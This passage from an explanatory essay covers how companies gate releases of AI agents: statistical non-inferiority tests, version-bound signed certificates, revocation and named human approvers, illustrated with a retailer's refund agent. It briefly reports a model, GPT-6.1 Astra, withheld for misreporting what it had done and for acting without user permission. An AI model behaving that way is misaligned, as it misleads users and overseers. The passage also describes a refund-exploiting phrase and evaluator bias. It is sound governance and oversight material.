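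This disagreement is partly about emphasis, because Buhl and colleagues also say that a developer should build a safety case during development and update it after release. The criticism applies more strongly to an organisation that commissions a safety case the week before launch. By then the retailer's engineers have already let the agent fill in email addresses, and the safety case can only show how often it gets them right. If they had started the case at the design stage, they might never have given the agent that choice. Still, the worked example by Feakins and colleagues outlines an argument about catastrophic risks from advanced models, so it doesn't establish that their fuller method finds more faults.

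OpenAI has proposed requiring this kind of evidence even before a release is considered. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines that would require structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and a model that uses tools during this training can already cause harm outside the laboratory. The company calls complete safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it does not expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power easily.

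OpenAI's training safety guidelines contain one good protection against safety that exists only on paper. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk. The team that wants to continue training then has to respond. The colleague is not an outsider, but is asked to find faults rather than approve a document. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case.

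OpenAI also withheld a model that September because of pre-release tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more often went ahead without asking the user for permission. The comparison stopped the release before customers encountered either fault. However, the tests did not require a complete safety case, and thezvi doubts that the new guidelines would be enough, although he considers them far better than current practice.

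Such caution slows development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. OpenAI's own account of its procedures, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, and acknowledges that this slowed releases.

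### A statistical test for a new version

The claim that a candidate is no worse than the incumbent needs a test that can fail. Lonkar proposes one as part of a framework called Evidence-Governed Evolution. He designed it for agents that propose changes to themselves, but it works the same way when an engineer writes the new prompt:

1. The team freezes the candidate and sets the metrics and thresholds before it sees any results.
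2. It draws fresh cases that nobody has used to build or tune the candidate. If the team later uses the results to improve the candidate, the improved version needs new cases.
3. The candidate and the version it has to match handle the same cases, and the evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 1.
4. On at least one primary metric, the candidate must beat the incumbent by a minimum amount that matters in practice.
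5. On every protected metric, the loss must stay within the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the team has agreed in advance to accept. Here the comparison is with a fixed reference version.
6. The candidate must pass every mandatory check, for example on permissions.

Steps 4 and 5 use a cautious estimate of the difference between the two versions. The estimate has to allow for chance and for an evaluator that favours the candidate. To measure that favouritism, the team takes a separate set of cases and scores both versions twice, once with the evaluator and once with a more trusted reference procedure, such as two employees who don't know which version wrote which answer. Lonkar wants this calibration repeated for every candidate, because a change of style can mislead the evaluator. The cautious estimate, or lower bound, is

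L = D − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − W − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

D is the candidate's average lead on n test cases, as scored by the evaluator, and W is the average amount by which the evaluator overstates that lead on m calibration cases. The two square roots are allowances for chance that come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from the true mean. The numbers e and c are the accepted probabilities that the first and second allowances, respectively, are too small. The calibration allowance has the larger constant because an overstatement can range from −2 to 2, while a lead can only range from −1 to 1.

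The team also has to account for repeated attempts. If each test wrongly passes a bad candidate 5% of the time, a team that tries 20 bad candidates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Lonkar therefore sets an error budget, α, for the whole series of candidates. For candidate number j and a total of R metric tests, he sets

e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)

The first candidate uses about 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the third 7%. The shares shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds the budget, however many candidates there are. A team can't restart the count after a rejection.

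Suppose that the retailer sets an error budget of 0.05 and tests its first candidate on two metrics, one primary and one protected. Then e and c are each about 0.0076. The sample size also depends on the spare margin, the distance between the candidate's true result and the threshold it has to pass. If the spare margin is 0.10 and the retailer splits it equally between the test and the calibration, Lonkar's formulas give

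n ≥ 8 ln(1/0.0076) / (0.5² × 0.10²), or about 15,600 test cases per metric

m ≥ 32 ln(1/0.0076) / (0.5² × 0.10²), or about 62,500 calibration cases per metric.

With samples of this size, each allowance for chance is 0.025. If the evaluator reports a lead of 0.18 and overstates it by 0.06, the lower bound is 0.18 − 0.025 − 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.07. If the required improvement is 0.05, the candidate passes. If the evaluator overstates the lead by 0.10 instead, the lower bound falls to 0.03 and the retailer keeps the incumbent, even though the measured lead is still 0.18.

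The test might be feasible, since 15,600 conversations are less than half a day's traffic, but the calibration is much harder. If an employee needs five minutes to judge an answer, reviewing both versions' answers to 62,500 cases takes about 10,400 hours, even if the same cases serve for both metrics. The tenth candidate would need almost twice as many cases. Lonkar describes these sample sizes as conservative, and other statistical methods could reduce them. The retailer could also avoid much of the human work where a program can check the answer exactly, for example by comparing the refund with the price in the order.

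The fixed reference version in step 5 prevents a slow decline. If the retailer compared each candidate only with its immediate predecessor and accepted a loss of 0.02 each time, ten updates could lower the score by 0.20 without failing a test. But a reference eventually becomes obsolete. To replace it, the team runs a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one on the same metric and the same kind of cases, and draws on the same error budget. The team can then add up the accepted losses. With a margin of 0.02 for the current candidate and 0.01 for each of three changes of reference, the total loss since the original version is at most 0.05, provided that all the statistical bounds hold.

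Lonkar tested the method in simulated campaigns of ten candidates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Beneficial candidates truly improved the primary metric by 0.25, harmful ones worsened it by 0.10, and the gate required an improvement of 0.05. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so this gate probably failed in almost every campaign where it could. The calibrated gate accepted no harmful candidates in any of the 3,000 campaigns.

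The simulation involved no real agent, and the contrast between the two gates depends on the numbers Lonkar chose. With an evaluator bias of 0.10, for example, a harmful candidate appeared to make no difference, and both gates rejected it. The calibrated gate also needed more data to accept all the beneficial candidates. With 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases per metric, it accepted 53% to 76% of them, depending on the bias, while the uncalibrated gate accepted them all. With 20,000 cases of each kind, both gates accepted them all.

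Lonkar also deliberately broke one of his assumptions by having the evaluator overrate candidates by 0.25 in the test but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. The calibrated gate then accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 cases in each sample. The retailer could make this mistake if it calibrated on short, simple conversations because staff can review them quickly, but the evaluator overrated the candidate most in long disputes. Calibration will also correct little if the reference procedure is wrong in the same way as the evaluator.

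### What a pass rate can hide

Tuan and Sanyal use a much simpler rule for their Trust Certificate. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved for deployment, one that passes between 80% and 95% goes to an authorised person for review, and one below 80% stays out of service. None of the agents in their pilot reached 95%. The rule is easy to apply and explain, and it works for a company's first agent because it doesn't require a comparison with an existing one. But Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative and have not compared them with incident rates in real deployments.

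A pass rate alone doesn't account for chance. Each test suite in the pilot had 30 scenarios. An agent that would pass 90% of such scenarios in the long run has an 18% chance of passing 29 or 30 of them, which is enough for approval.

The rate also covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having a language model write them. Their own method, which gives the model a structured description of an industry's rules and terms, covered an average of 48% of 125 legal and regulatory requirements. That was the best of the four, but their framework requires 95%. An agent could therefore pass every scenario in such a suite with about half of the requirements untested. Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in agents, and the suites detected between 40% and 57% of them when run, depending on the method. One of the two founded the company whose platform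 the study evaluates, but they report these unfavourable results openly.

The most serious problem is that every failure counts the same. Suppose the retailer tests two candidates on 1,000 conversations each. One fails 60 times, always by asking for a receipt it already has. The other fails ten times, each time by giving a home address to a stranger. The first scores 94% and goes to review, while the second scores 99% and passes. At 40,000 conversations a day, the second would disclose about 400 addresses.

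Lonkar's test can also hide severe failures if its metric is an average. A non-inferiority margin of 0.02 would allow wrong refunds to rise from 0.4% of conversations to 2.4%, or 960 a day. If the retailer reduced the margin to 0.002, Lonkar's formulas would require about 39 million test conversations and 156 million for calibration, even if the two versions were equally good. Together, that is more than 13 years of the retailer's traffic. Much of this total results from a bound that ignores how rare wrong refunds are. A rough calculation that accounts for their rarity gives about 47,000 test conversations, but it assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes.

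Lonkar recognises the problem and recommends separate limits for rare catastrophic events, so that a good average can't compensate for them. Such limits are hard to verify. If 1,000 test conversations contain no disclosed address, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 120 disclosures a day. To show fewer than one a day, the retailer would need about 120,000 realistic test conversations without a single failure. It would do better to remove home addresses from what the order-lookup tool returns. The agent could then no longer disclose an address from an order, and the retailer could check this by testing the tool, which is an ordinary program.

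## The case for certificates that a machine can check

Even excellent tests can't justify a release if they were run on a different version of the agent. Suppose the retailer finishes its tests on Friday and the refunds manager approves the release. On Monday an engineer adds a sentence to the prompt and deploys the agent, so the retailer is now running a version that nobody has tested.

People who favour certificates want each approval to be a signed file that identifies the exact version approved, because busy staff forget written rules. The deployment system would check for this file before each release and block any version without one. If an engineer changed the prompt of an approved agent, the system would block the new version, and the engineer would have to send it back through the gate.

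### How software suppliers tie evidence to a version

The method comes from the software supply chain, the companies and programs that handle software between its developer and its user. A company that installs a program usually didn't build it, and an attacker may have replaced it on the way. The company therefore wants an attestation, a signed statement that a certain fact holds of a certain file. This takes three steps:

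1. A build service calculates a hash of the finished file.
2. The service writes a statement containing the hash and a claim about the file, such as where its source code came from. It signs the statement with a private key that only it holds.
3. Before installation, another program checks the signature with the matching public key. It also calculates the hash of the file it is about to install and compares it with the one in the statement.

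If anyone changes a single character of the file after the second step, the hashes differ and the installation stops. In-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open framework for such statements, has programs match statements to files purely by hash and makes file names optional. A name such as "refund-agent-final" therefore doesn't affect which statements apply to a file.

The installing company also has to decide in advance which build services to trust and what source and build settings to expect. *Verifying artifacts*, from SLSA, a project that sets rules for secure software builds, describes recognising a build service either by a fixed key or through Sigstore, a public signing system. In the Sigstore example, the trusted signer is one particular automated workflow on GitHub. The company then compares the actual source and build settings with the expected values, and should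 reject any setting it doesn't recognise.

An early version of SLSA's rules explained how to produce the statements but not how to check them. SLSA later called this a large gap, because most of the threats it addresses remain until someone checks the statements. A retailer that signs its test reports but never checks them has the same gap.

SLSA also defines a summary of a completed check, which contains the file's hash, the time, the policy, the attestations examined and the result (PASSED or FAILED). This is close to an evidence certificate, but it covers where the file came from and how it was built, so an agent that passes can still refund the wrong order.

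### What an approval has to identify

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, applies this approach to coding agents that produce software, firmware and circuit boards. In Koch's design, an approval identifies:

- the exact item, by type, name and hash
- the requirements, pass marks and policy that apply to it
- the permitted action, such as deployment to one environment
- the person who gave the approval, and that person's authority
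- the period after which it lapses.

An approval also works only once. Like Lonkar, Koch wants the pass marks fixed before testing begins, though the team may propose different ones for later candidates.

Koch also limits what each kind of evidence can establish. A unit test, which checks one small piece of code, cannot show that a manager agreed to the release, nor can a review by a second language model show that someone outside the team looked at it. If a test service reports a fact outside its assigned list, the system rejects the evidence. It also leaves a claim unproven if the evidence contains both a pass and a failure for that claim.

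In July 2024, CrowdStrike relied partly on evidence about earlier patterns. These rules would have excluded that evidence, but not the mistaken pass from the company's validation program. A version-bound gate would have stopped the release only if CrowdStrike's policy had also required a live test of the new pattern.

The system checks everything again just before the action takes effect, in case the item, the policy or the approver's authority has changed. So far, Koch has published data formats, decision rules and tests showing that a program can apply the rules consistently to prepared examples. Koch has not yet connected the formats and rules to a coding agent in live use, and proposes a field study to find out whether they reduce defects at an acceptable cost.

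### Separate keys for separate facts

If one program signs all the evidence, an attacker who steals its key can forge all of it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, avoids this by copying how institutions control powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, and each comes from a separate source. The software version works like this for a coding agent that wants to deploy its work:

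1. The agent asks a central program, the hub, for permission to deploy. The hub issues a random request number and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent takes the number to the test service, the code-review service and the security scanner. Each checks its own fact, then signs the answer together with the request number and an expiry time.
3. The agent brings the answers to the hub, which checks that all of them are present, current, correctly signed and issued for this request.
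4. The hub applies a fixed rule. In the worked example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must approve, no comment may remain unresolved, and the scanner must find no serious vulnerability.
5. If the rule allows it, the hub deploys the code or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It refuses in all other cases, and logs every decision.

The agent holds none of the keys, so it can carry the evidence but can't forge it. It also can't reuse an old test result, because that result has the wrong request number.

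However, the test result in the example contains no hash of the code. If an engineer changes the code after the tests but before the security scan, the two results could have the same request number but describe different versions. The retailer can prevent this by putting the version's hash in the request and having each service sign it.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working demonstration and two worked examples, one for deployment and one for prescribing, but no measurements. The design also leaves a short interval between check and use. For example, a scanner might clear the code at 12:00 with an expiry time of 12:05, and a researcher might announce a new vulnerability at 12:02. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but requires more frequent checks. A signature shows only who vouched for a fact, so a signed fact can still be false.

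### A certificate that an operator can withdraw

If someone discovers a serious fault an hour after approval, waiting for the certificate to expire is too slow. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* describes a system that lets the operator withdraw a certificate before it expires. The system is meant for agents that change cloud infrastructure, and one of the paper's case studies covers a coding agent that tries to deploy a patch.

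The agent has no credentials of its own and can only make a proposal. A program turns the proposal into a contract that lists the code changes, the target, the conditions before and after, and a way to undo the change. Another program collects the build record, test results and security scans, and calculates a hash of them. A third estimates how serious a mistake would be:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

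B is the number of systems affected, P the extra privileges needed, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing the action and U the uncertainty. Engineers set the five weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert judgement.

The score and the operator's policy determine which checks the proposal needs. Restarting a simple service needs only a check against fixed rules. A firewall change that scores 8.5 needs several automated reviewers and human signatures. No agent may delete audit logs. For deployments, a low-risk canary goes to the automated reviewers, while a database migration goes to people as well. If the proposal passes, the system issues a certificate.

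A program called the broker holds the only credentials that can change the infrastructure. Before it acts, it checks the certificate's signature, contract, expiry time and policy version, and compares the live system with the evidence. It also compares a revocation number in the certificate with the current one. To withdraw a group of certificates, an operator raises the current number, and the broker then rejects every certificate in the group whose number is lower.

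If evidence becomes stale, the system stops issuing certificates in the affected area. A new policy version invalidates existing certificates. If someone may have stolen a key, the operator revokes unused certificates and replaces the key. When the broker can't obtain the current revocation number, it refuses actions with serious consequences. None of these measures can reverse an action the broker has already carried out.

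*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* reports tests of a prototype in which 500 proposals were run five times on one workstation. The tests simulated the infrastructure and replayed recorded or synthetic evidence. The broker's check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, and review by three automated reviewers took 185 milliseconds. The system chose the same checks as a panel of three engineers for 96.8% of proposals.

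It also admitted unsafe proposals at a rate of 0.4%, or ten cases if the rate refers to all 2,500 attempts. Those certificates would have passed the broker's checks. The measurements suggest that checking certificates adds little delay, but they don't show how the system would perform in a real data centre.

The design depends on the infrastructure accepting changes only from the broker. If the retailer's engineers keep a password that lets them deploy directly, they will probably use it to deploy without a certificate during the first urgent incident.

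### An approval that lapsed at 14:59

The best evidence from real work comes from MewDesign, a company that sells AI design software. *Loop Engineering* describes how its coding agents plan, write, review and release code. Staff approve changes in comments on GitHub, and a program records who approved what action, for which version and target, and whether anyone has already used the approval. One change went through these steps in a day:

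- At 05:17 the planning agent recorded its plan. An employee replied at 05:59, but the program ignored the reply because it contained words besides the exact approval phrase. It accepted a second reply at 08:03.
- The reviewing agent recorded its review at 11:40, and the release agent locked the version at 12:42. An employee approved that exact version at 13:52.
- At 14:16 the release agent confirmed that the right version was running in the test environment. The service had not restarted, and two tests of the complete system had passed.
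- At 14:59 further review produced a new version. The lock, the approval and the test evidence all lapsed.
- At 15:56 the reviewing agent looked at the replacement. The automated tests showed a pass, but they had tested the change together with an older state of the code it was due to join. The agent stopped.

The stop at 15:56 matters more than the one at 14:59 because many people would have accepted the passed tests, while a comparison of version numbers could have caught the new version. A hash of the retailer's prompts would miss the same kind of problem if the refund service had changed since the tests.

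The audit found 50 records on 26 work items, created over two and a half days in July 2026. Five changes reached a version lock. Three went on to the test environment, and two stopped before anyone merged the code. *Loop Engineering* doesn't present this as a success rate. The study has no comparison group and covers only one company, and the system's main designer carried out the audit.

The records are also weaker proof than a signed certificate. The agents post comments through an employee's GitHub account, so an auditor can't reliably tell a person's approval from an agent's text. A version could change between the program's check and its next step. Even so, a company can use version-bound approval in daily work, at least for a test environment. People at MewDesign still control every production release.

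### A certificate for the refund agent

The table below combines these designs in one certificate for the first live stage of the retailer's canary plan. The entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | The deployment system blocks the agent if |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One hash of the prompts, orchestration code, tool definitions, memory rules and permissions | The hash of the running system differs |
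| Hosted model | The provider's exact version name | The agent calls a different name, or one that the provider can redirect |
| Intended use | Refunds on online orders | Someone connects it to other work |
| Limits | 1% of customers; 50 euros per refund; 2,000 euros a day | The refund service has looser settings |
| Evidence | Hash of the evidence package; each signed result with its date | A required result is missing, failed or out of date |
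| Evaluator | Version of the scoring program and its measured error | The program has changed since the retailer measured its error |
| Release policy | Hash of the conditions for release | The retailer has adopted new conditions |
| Verdict and waivers | Approved; staff handle handwritten receipts until 31 January | The waiver has lapsed |
| Rollback version | Hash of the incumbent | The incumbent is not ready to take over |
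| Approvals | Refunds manager and lead engineer, for this configuration and evidence | A signature is missing or concerns another version |
| Validity | 2 November, 08:00, to 9 November, 08:00 | The period has ended |
| Revocation number | 17 | The current number is higher |
| Signature | Made with the release service's key | The signature is invalid or the retailer no longer trusts the key |

The second live stage allows refunds of up to 100 euros, so it needs a new certificate. If the rest of the configuration is unchanged, the retailer can reuse the earlier tests and add the results of the first stage. It also has to test claims between 50 and 100 euros, which the agent could not pay before.

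In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, the broker checks a certificate once, just before a single action, but the refund agent stays in service for weeks. The program that assigns customers to the agent therefore has to repeat the check, perhaps every minute, and send new customers to the incumbent when the certificate lapses.

The retailer must also decide in advance what happens when the revocation service fails. If every agent needs a valid certificate, a rule that stops agents whenever their revocation status can't be checked would stop the incumbent too, leaving staff with 40,000 conversations a day. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* allows a program to keep using the last known revocation state for a limited time. With a one-hour limit, an agent at full release might handle about 1,700 conversations under an already revoked certificate, which may be acceptable for small refunds.

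### When the provider changes the model

A certificate works well when a provider retires a model and gives notice. The retailer has to put a new version name in its configuration, which doesn't match the old certificate, so the new version goes through the gate. But if the provider can redirect the name to another model, as OpenAI does with `chat-latest`, every field still matches after the model has changed. The deployment system should refuse to certify such names.

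The hardest case is a model that changes but keeps its name, as when OpenAI corrected the image encoder of GPT-5.4 on 13 March. The certificate identifies the model only by name, so none of its fields change and the deployment system would keep accepting it. Someone at the retailer has to read the provider's notice and raise the revocation number from 17 to 18. At the next check, the system rejects the certificate and sends new customers to the incumbent.

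But the incumbent probably uses the same hosted model, so it has probably changed too. The retailer no longer has a tested version to return to. It can send claims with photographs to staff, or keep the agent in service under a short-term certificate with a low refund cap while it repeats the tests.

The retailer doesn't have to repeat all of its tests. Koch proposes that each piece of evidence should list what it depends on, including the source code, policy, tools, model and data. After a change, the system marks the evidence as unchanged, stale, unknown or in need of a new check, and allows reuse only if the evidence is unchanged and its list is complete. The retailer's tests with photographs would be stale. Its test that sent 500 oversized requests directly to the refund service would still count, because that test didn't involve a model.

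Text-only tests are harder to classify. OpenAI described the correction as a change to the image encoder, but the retailer can't verify that nothing else changed, so it should at least rerun a sample of them. If a provider gives no notice, the retailer must rely on repeated tests of the agent's behaviour, which may miss a small change because the answers vary even without one.

### Whether constant change makes certificates unworkable

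Many agents change far more often than once every 31 days, the length of the retailer's canary. If each change voids the certificate, the team may stop making improvements or look for ways around the gate. *ICAN-Deploy* gives the example of a million self-driving vehicles that each receive one upgrade a week. If every upgrade creates a new identity, operators, insurers and regulators have to process a million changes a week, and renewing a certification usually takes hours or days.

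*ICAN-Deploy* proposes identifying a robot by a hash that covers the names of its capabilities, its standing instructions, two policy files, its assigned persona and the version of its runtime software. The hash leaves out the versions of the capabilities, so a robot that can grasp and place objects keeps its identity when version 1.1.0 of "grasp" replaces version 1.0.0. Its certificate can stay in force through any number of such upgrades. The robot gets a new identity if the operator adds a capability or edits a policy.

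The developers ran 100 canary upgrades on a simulated robot arm, and the hash was the same at all 400 recorded steps. A variant that included version numbers in the hash produced three different hashes in each of its 100 upgrades.

These results confirm that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence about safety. The hash could not change, because the upgrade changed nothing that the hash covers. *ICAN-Deploy* discusses the risk that its main result is true by definition, and cites the variant as evidence that the choice of fields matters. The choice does matter, but the variant can't show that the robot should still be certified after an upgrade.

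The paper also accepts that a later version of "grasp" could behave in any way under the same identity, for example by using more force. It leaves that problem to other checks in the robot's software. But those checks let a canary that received no traffic go on to full release, as one of the system's tests confirms. A new version could therefore enter service under the old certificate without having performed any task.

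The retailer would run into the same problem. Suppose its refund service switches from euros to cents but the tool is still called "refund". An agent that requests 40 would then refund 40 cents instead of €40, and a certificate based on tool names would remain valid. The retailer can give its agent a permanent name to make the audit log easier to follow, but the certificate should cover the exact version.

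Another way to reduce the work would be to ignore changes that don't affect meaning. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) does this for single actions. A program translates each command into a standard description and ties the approval to that description, so an agent can't escape a rule by wrapping the same command in another one. The approval lapses if the target, policy, agent, session or supporting proof changes. Wang reports that in 384 test cases this worked better than comparing the text of commands, although the tests come from the company that sells the system.

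This works for commands because a program can often determine what they do. No program can reliably determine whether two prompts will have the same effect on a language model, and people can misjudge it too, as Anthropic did with its instruction about verbosity. The retailer should therefore assume that every test of the agent's behaviour depends on the prompt and the model, and treat even a changed comma in a prompt as a new version.

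A computer can issue and check a certificate in well under a second, so nearly all of the work is in the testing. The retailer can require a new certificate for every change and still use Lonkar's risk tiers to decide how much testing each one needs. But if the retailer requires too little testing in the lightest tier, its certificates will identify the running version exactly but give very little evidence that it works.

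## The case for a named person who answers for the release

The retailer's deployment system can check within a second whether a candidate has met the conditions for release, but not whether those conditions are the right ones. Suppose the new agent reduces wrong refunds from 160 a day to 120, but also turns away 60 more customers a day who have valid claims. Tests can measure both effects, but whether the savings justify the unfair refusals depends on what the retailer thinks it owes its customers.

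People who favour sign-off argue that someone has to make this choice and answer for it, even with an automatic gate, which only moves the choice earlier. In Lonkar's test, a program compares the result with a non-inferiority margin, but somebody chose the margin, the metrics and the error budget. If nobody signed for those numbers, the retailer may discover after an accident that an engineer copied them from an example.

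The person who decides has to understand the evidence, have the authority to refuse and stand to lose something if the decision is bad. A refunds manager who has never read a failed conversation will find it hard to judge what a failure rate means for customers. If she hears about the release only after the company has announced it and let its temporary staff go, she can refuse only in theory. And if she will be in another department by the time the complaints arrive, she has little reason to read the evidence closely.

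Having something to lose can also make a person too cautious. If the retailer blames the manager for every bad release but never for delaying a good one, she will delay, and the incumbent will keep making 160 wrong refunds a day. The retailer should therefore ask for written reasons when she refuses a release as well as when she approves one. The retailer could also make her a scapegoat, for example by cutting the testing budget and then blaming her for a fault the tests would have found. She is better protected if the record shows which tests she asked for and didn't get.

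### What a signature should assert

A click on a button marked "Approve" tells a later reader very little. Koch's format for approvals already identifies the version, the permitted action and the expiry date. The signer should add what she read and which harms she accepts. For the first live stage of the canary plan, the refunds manager might sign this:

> I have read the summary of the evidence package, the list of known failures, the reviewer's objections and 30 conversations in which the agent failed. I have not checked the statistics and rely on the reviewer for them. I accept a loss of up to 2,000 euros a day because the tests suggest that this version will make fewer wrong refunds than the current one. I also accept that the agent misreads handwritten receipts, which staff will handle until 31 January. I do not accept the disclosure of one customer's data to another; if that happens,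 the agent stops. This approval covers refunds on online orders for 1% of customers from 2 to 9 November. It lapses earlier if the model or the refund service changes.

In the second sentence, the manager states what she took on trust, which shows an investigator where to look if the statistics turn out to be wrong. A full evidence package could run to hundreds of pages, and nobody will believe that she checked all of it. Whoever writes the summary has a lot of influence over her decision, so the reviewer should at least check the summary against the package.

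The manager's statement does, on a small scale, what two AI laboratories require for their own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, requires an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

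### Who produces, reviews, approves and stops

Two people sign the certificate in the retailer's canary plan. The lead engineer, whose team produced the evidence, attests that it is complete and belongs to this version. The refunds manager accepts the risk. The engineer shouldn't do both, because people who have worked on a candidate for months want to see it released and may have stopped noticing its faults.

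An independent reviewer looks for what the producers missed. The reviewer should be able to repeat a test, ask for a new one and send objections directly to the approver. If the objections go through the lead engineer first, the engineer may soften them without meaning to. OpenAI uses a version of this role when it asks a colleague to write a dissent report on a training run. The reviewer doesn't approve the release, because a person who has to defend a decision is less free to criticise it.

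The on-call owner, here the engineer on duty, may stop the agent at any hour without anyone else's approval, as in the canary plan. Restarting it should require the approver's consent, because whatever prompted the stop may also have undermined the evidence for the release. Making the agent easier to stop than to restart is sensible as long as staff can take over the conversations.

A company with five employees can't give each role to a different person. It can still make sure that the person who wrote a change does not approve it, and pay an outsider for a day's review before a large release.

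For the refund agent, the other roles depend on the size of the change.

| Change | Who produces the evidence | Who reviews it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: a reworded sentence in the prompt | The engineer who wrote it | Another engineer | Refunds manager, through a standing approval that she renews every three months |
| Medium: a new rule for retrieving notes about customers | Lead engineer's team | Privacy officer; an engineer from another team | Refunds manager, for this version only |
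| Large: a successor model | Lead engineer's team | Privacy officer; internal auditor with help from a testing specialist | Refunds manager for each canary stage; finance director for full release |
| New use: insurance claims | Lead engineer's team and claims staff | A reviewer from outside the company | Managing director |
| Emergency: a fix for a fault that is harming customers | Engineer on duty | A second engineer at once; the usual reviewer on the next working day | Refunds manager or her deputy, for 24 hours |

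The finance director is involved because full release, unlike each live canary stage, has no daily budget. An agent that paid out 200 euros in each of 40,000 daily conversations would cost the company 8 million euros a day. That is very unlikely, but a refunds manager should not be able to accept that risk on the company's behalf.

A standing approval is a signature given in advance for a class of changes. For example, the refunds manager might allow engineers to release wording changes that pass a fixed set of tests, up to a stated number a month. She answers for the rule, and the engineers answer for applying it. Without a standing approval, she would have to sign several times a day and would soon stop reading what she signed. Because someone might misclassify a consequential change as minor, any engineer should be able to move a change to a higher class, but moving it down should require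 the reviewer's agreement.

### Conditions, waivers and emergency releases

Approvers often want to attach a condition to their approval. This works when a program can check the condition, as with a daily limit on refunds, or when someone is responsible for meeting it by a set date. "Approved, provided that monitoring improves" gives no date and makes nobody responsible, so the agent would go into service and the monitoring might never improve. The refunds manager could instead require the lead engineer to add an alarm for duplicate refunds by 5 November, and let the approval lapse at noon that day if the alarm doesn't work.

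The person who grants a waiver should not be the one whose deadline depends on it, and some requirements should never be waived. In the retailer's case, these might include the limit on refunds and the rule that customers can't see each other's orders.

Laboratories face a version of this problem when a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. They may then argue that their own model adds little to the danger that already exists. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models, the company may adjust its safeguards in this situation if it:

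- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly
- keeps its protection stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic instead requires approval from higher up when such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The chief executive and one colleague normally approve the risk report, but in these cases the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve it. The two approaches would work well together, because people can more easily interpret conditions generously when they judge their own compliance.

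Emergency releases need a shorter process. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, customers discover a phrase that makes the agent pay refunds without an order number. The engineer on duty stops the agent, changes the refund service so that it rejects any payment without an order, repeats the attack and tests a few ordinary claims. A second engineer reads the change, and the refunds manager approves the release by telephone for 24 hours. The usual reviewer sees the full test results on Monday. If the results are missing or the new version has failed, the approval lapses.

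The emergency route should be open only when leaving things as they are would cause more harm than a lightly tested fix. A missed launch date doesn't qualify. Similarly, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a rapidly developing risk of severe harm triggers a fast-track review. If a team uses its emergency route every week, the normal gate is probably too slow and needs redesigning.

### Medicine batches and company accounts

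The closest precedent for a release signature is in medicine manufacturing. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code on medicines for human use, every authorised manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. This person normally needs a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and at least two years' practical experience with authorised manufacturers, though a longer degree can reduce the experience required.

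The Qualified Person must ensure that the manufacturer made and checked each batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. For batches imported from outside the EU, the duty includes a full analysis in a member state, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country that makes this unnecessary. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in a register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. The manufacturer can't sell the batch without this certification. A member state may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as it opens proceedings for neglect of these duties.

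One person can't repeat every test on every batch, so Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets the Qualified Person rely on the manufacturer's quality system and on confirmations by Qualified Persons at other sites. The signature therefore rests largely on other people's work, as the refunds manager's would. To make up for this, the law requires the Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch to know the steps involved in detail.

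The American precedent concerns company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that:

- they have reviewed the report
- to their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything material, and the accounts fairly present the company's condition
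- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with an important role in them.

Section 906 adds a second certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Section 404 requires managers to assess their controls each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls.

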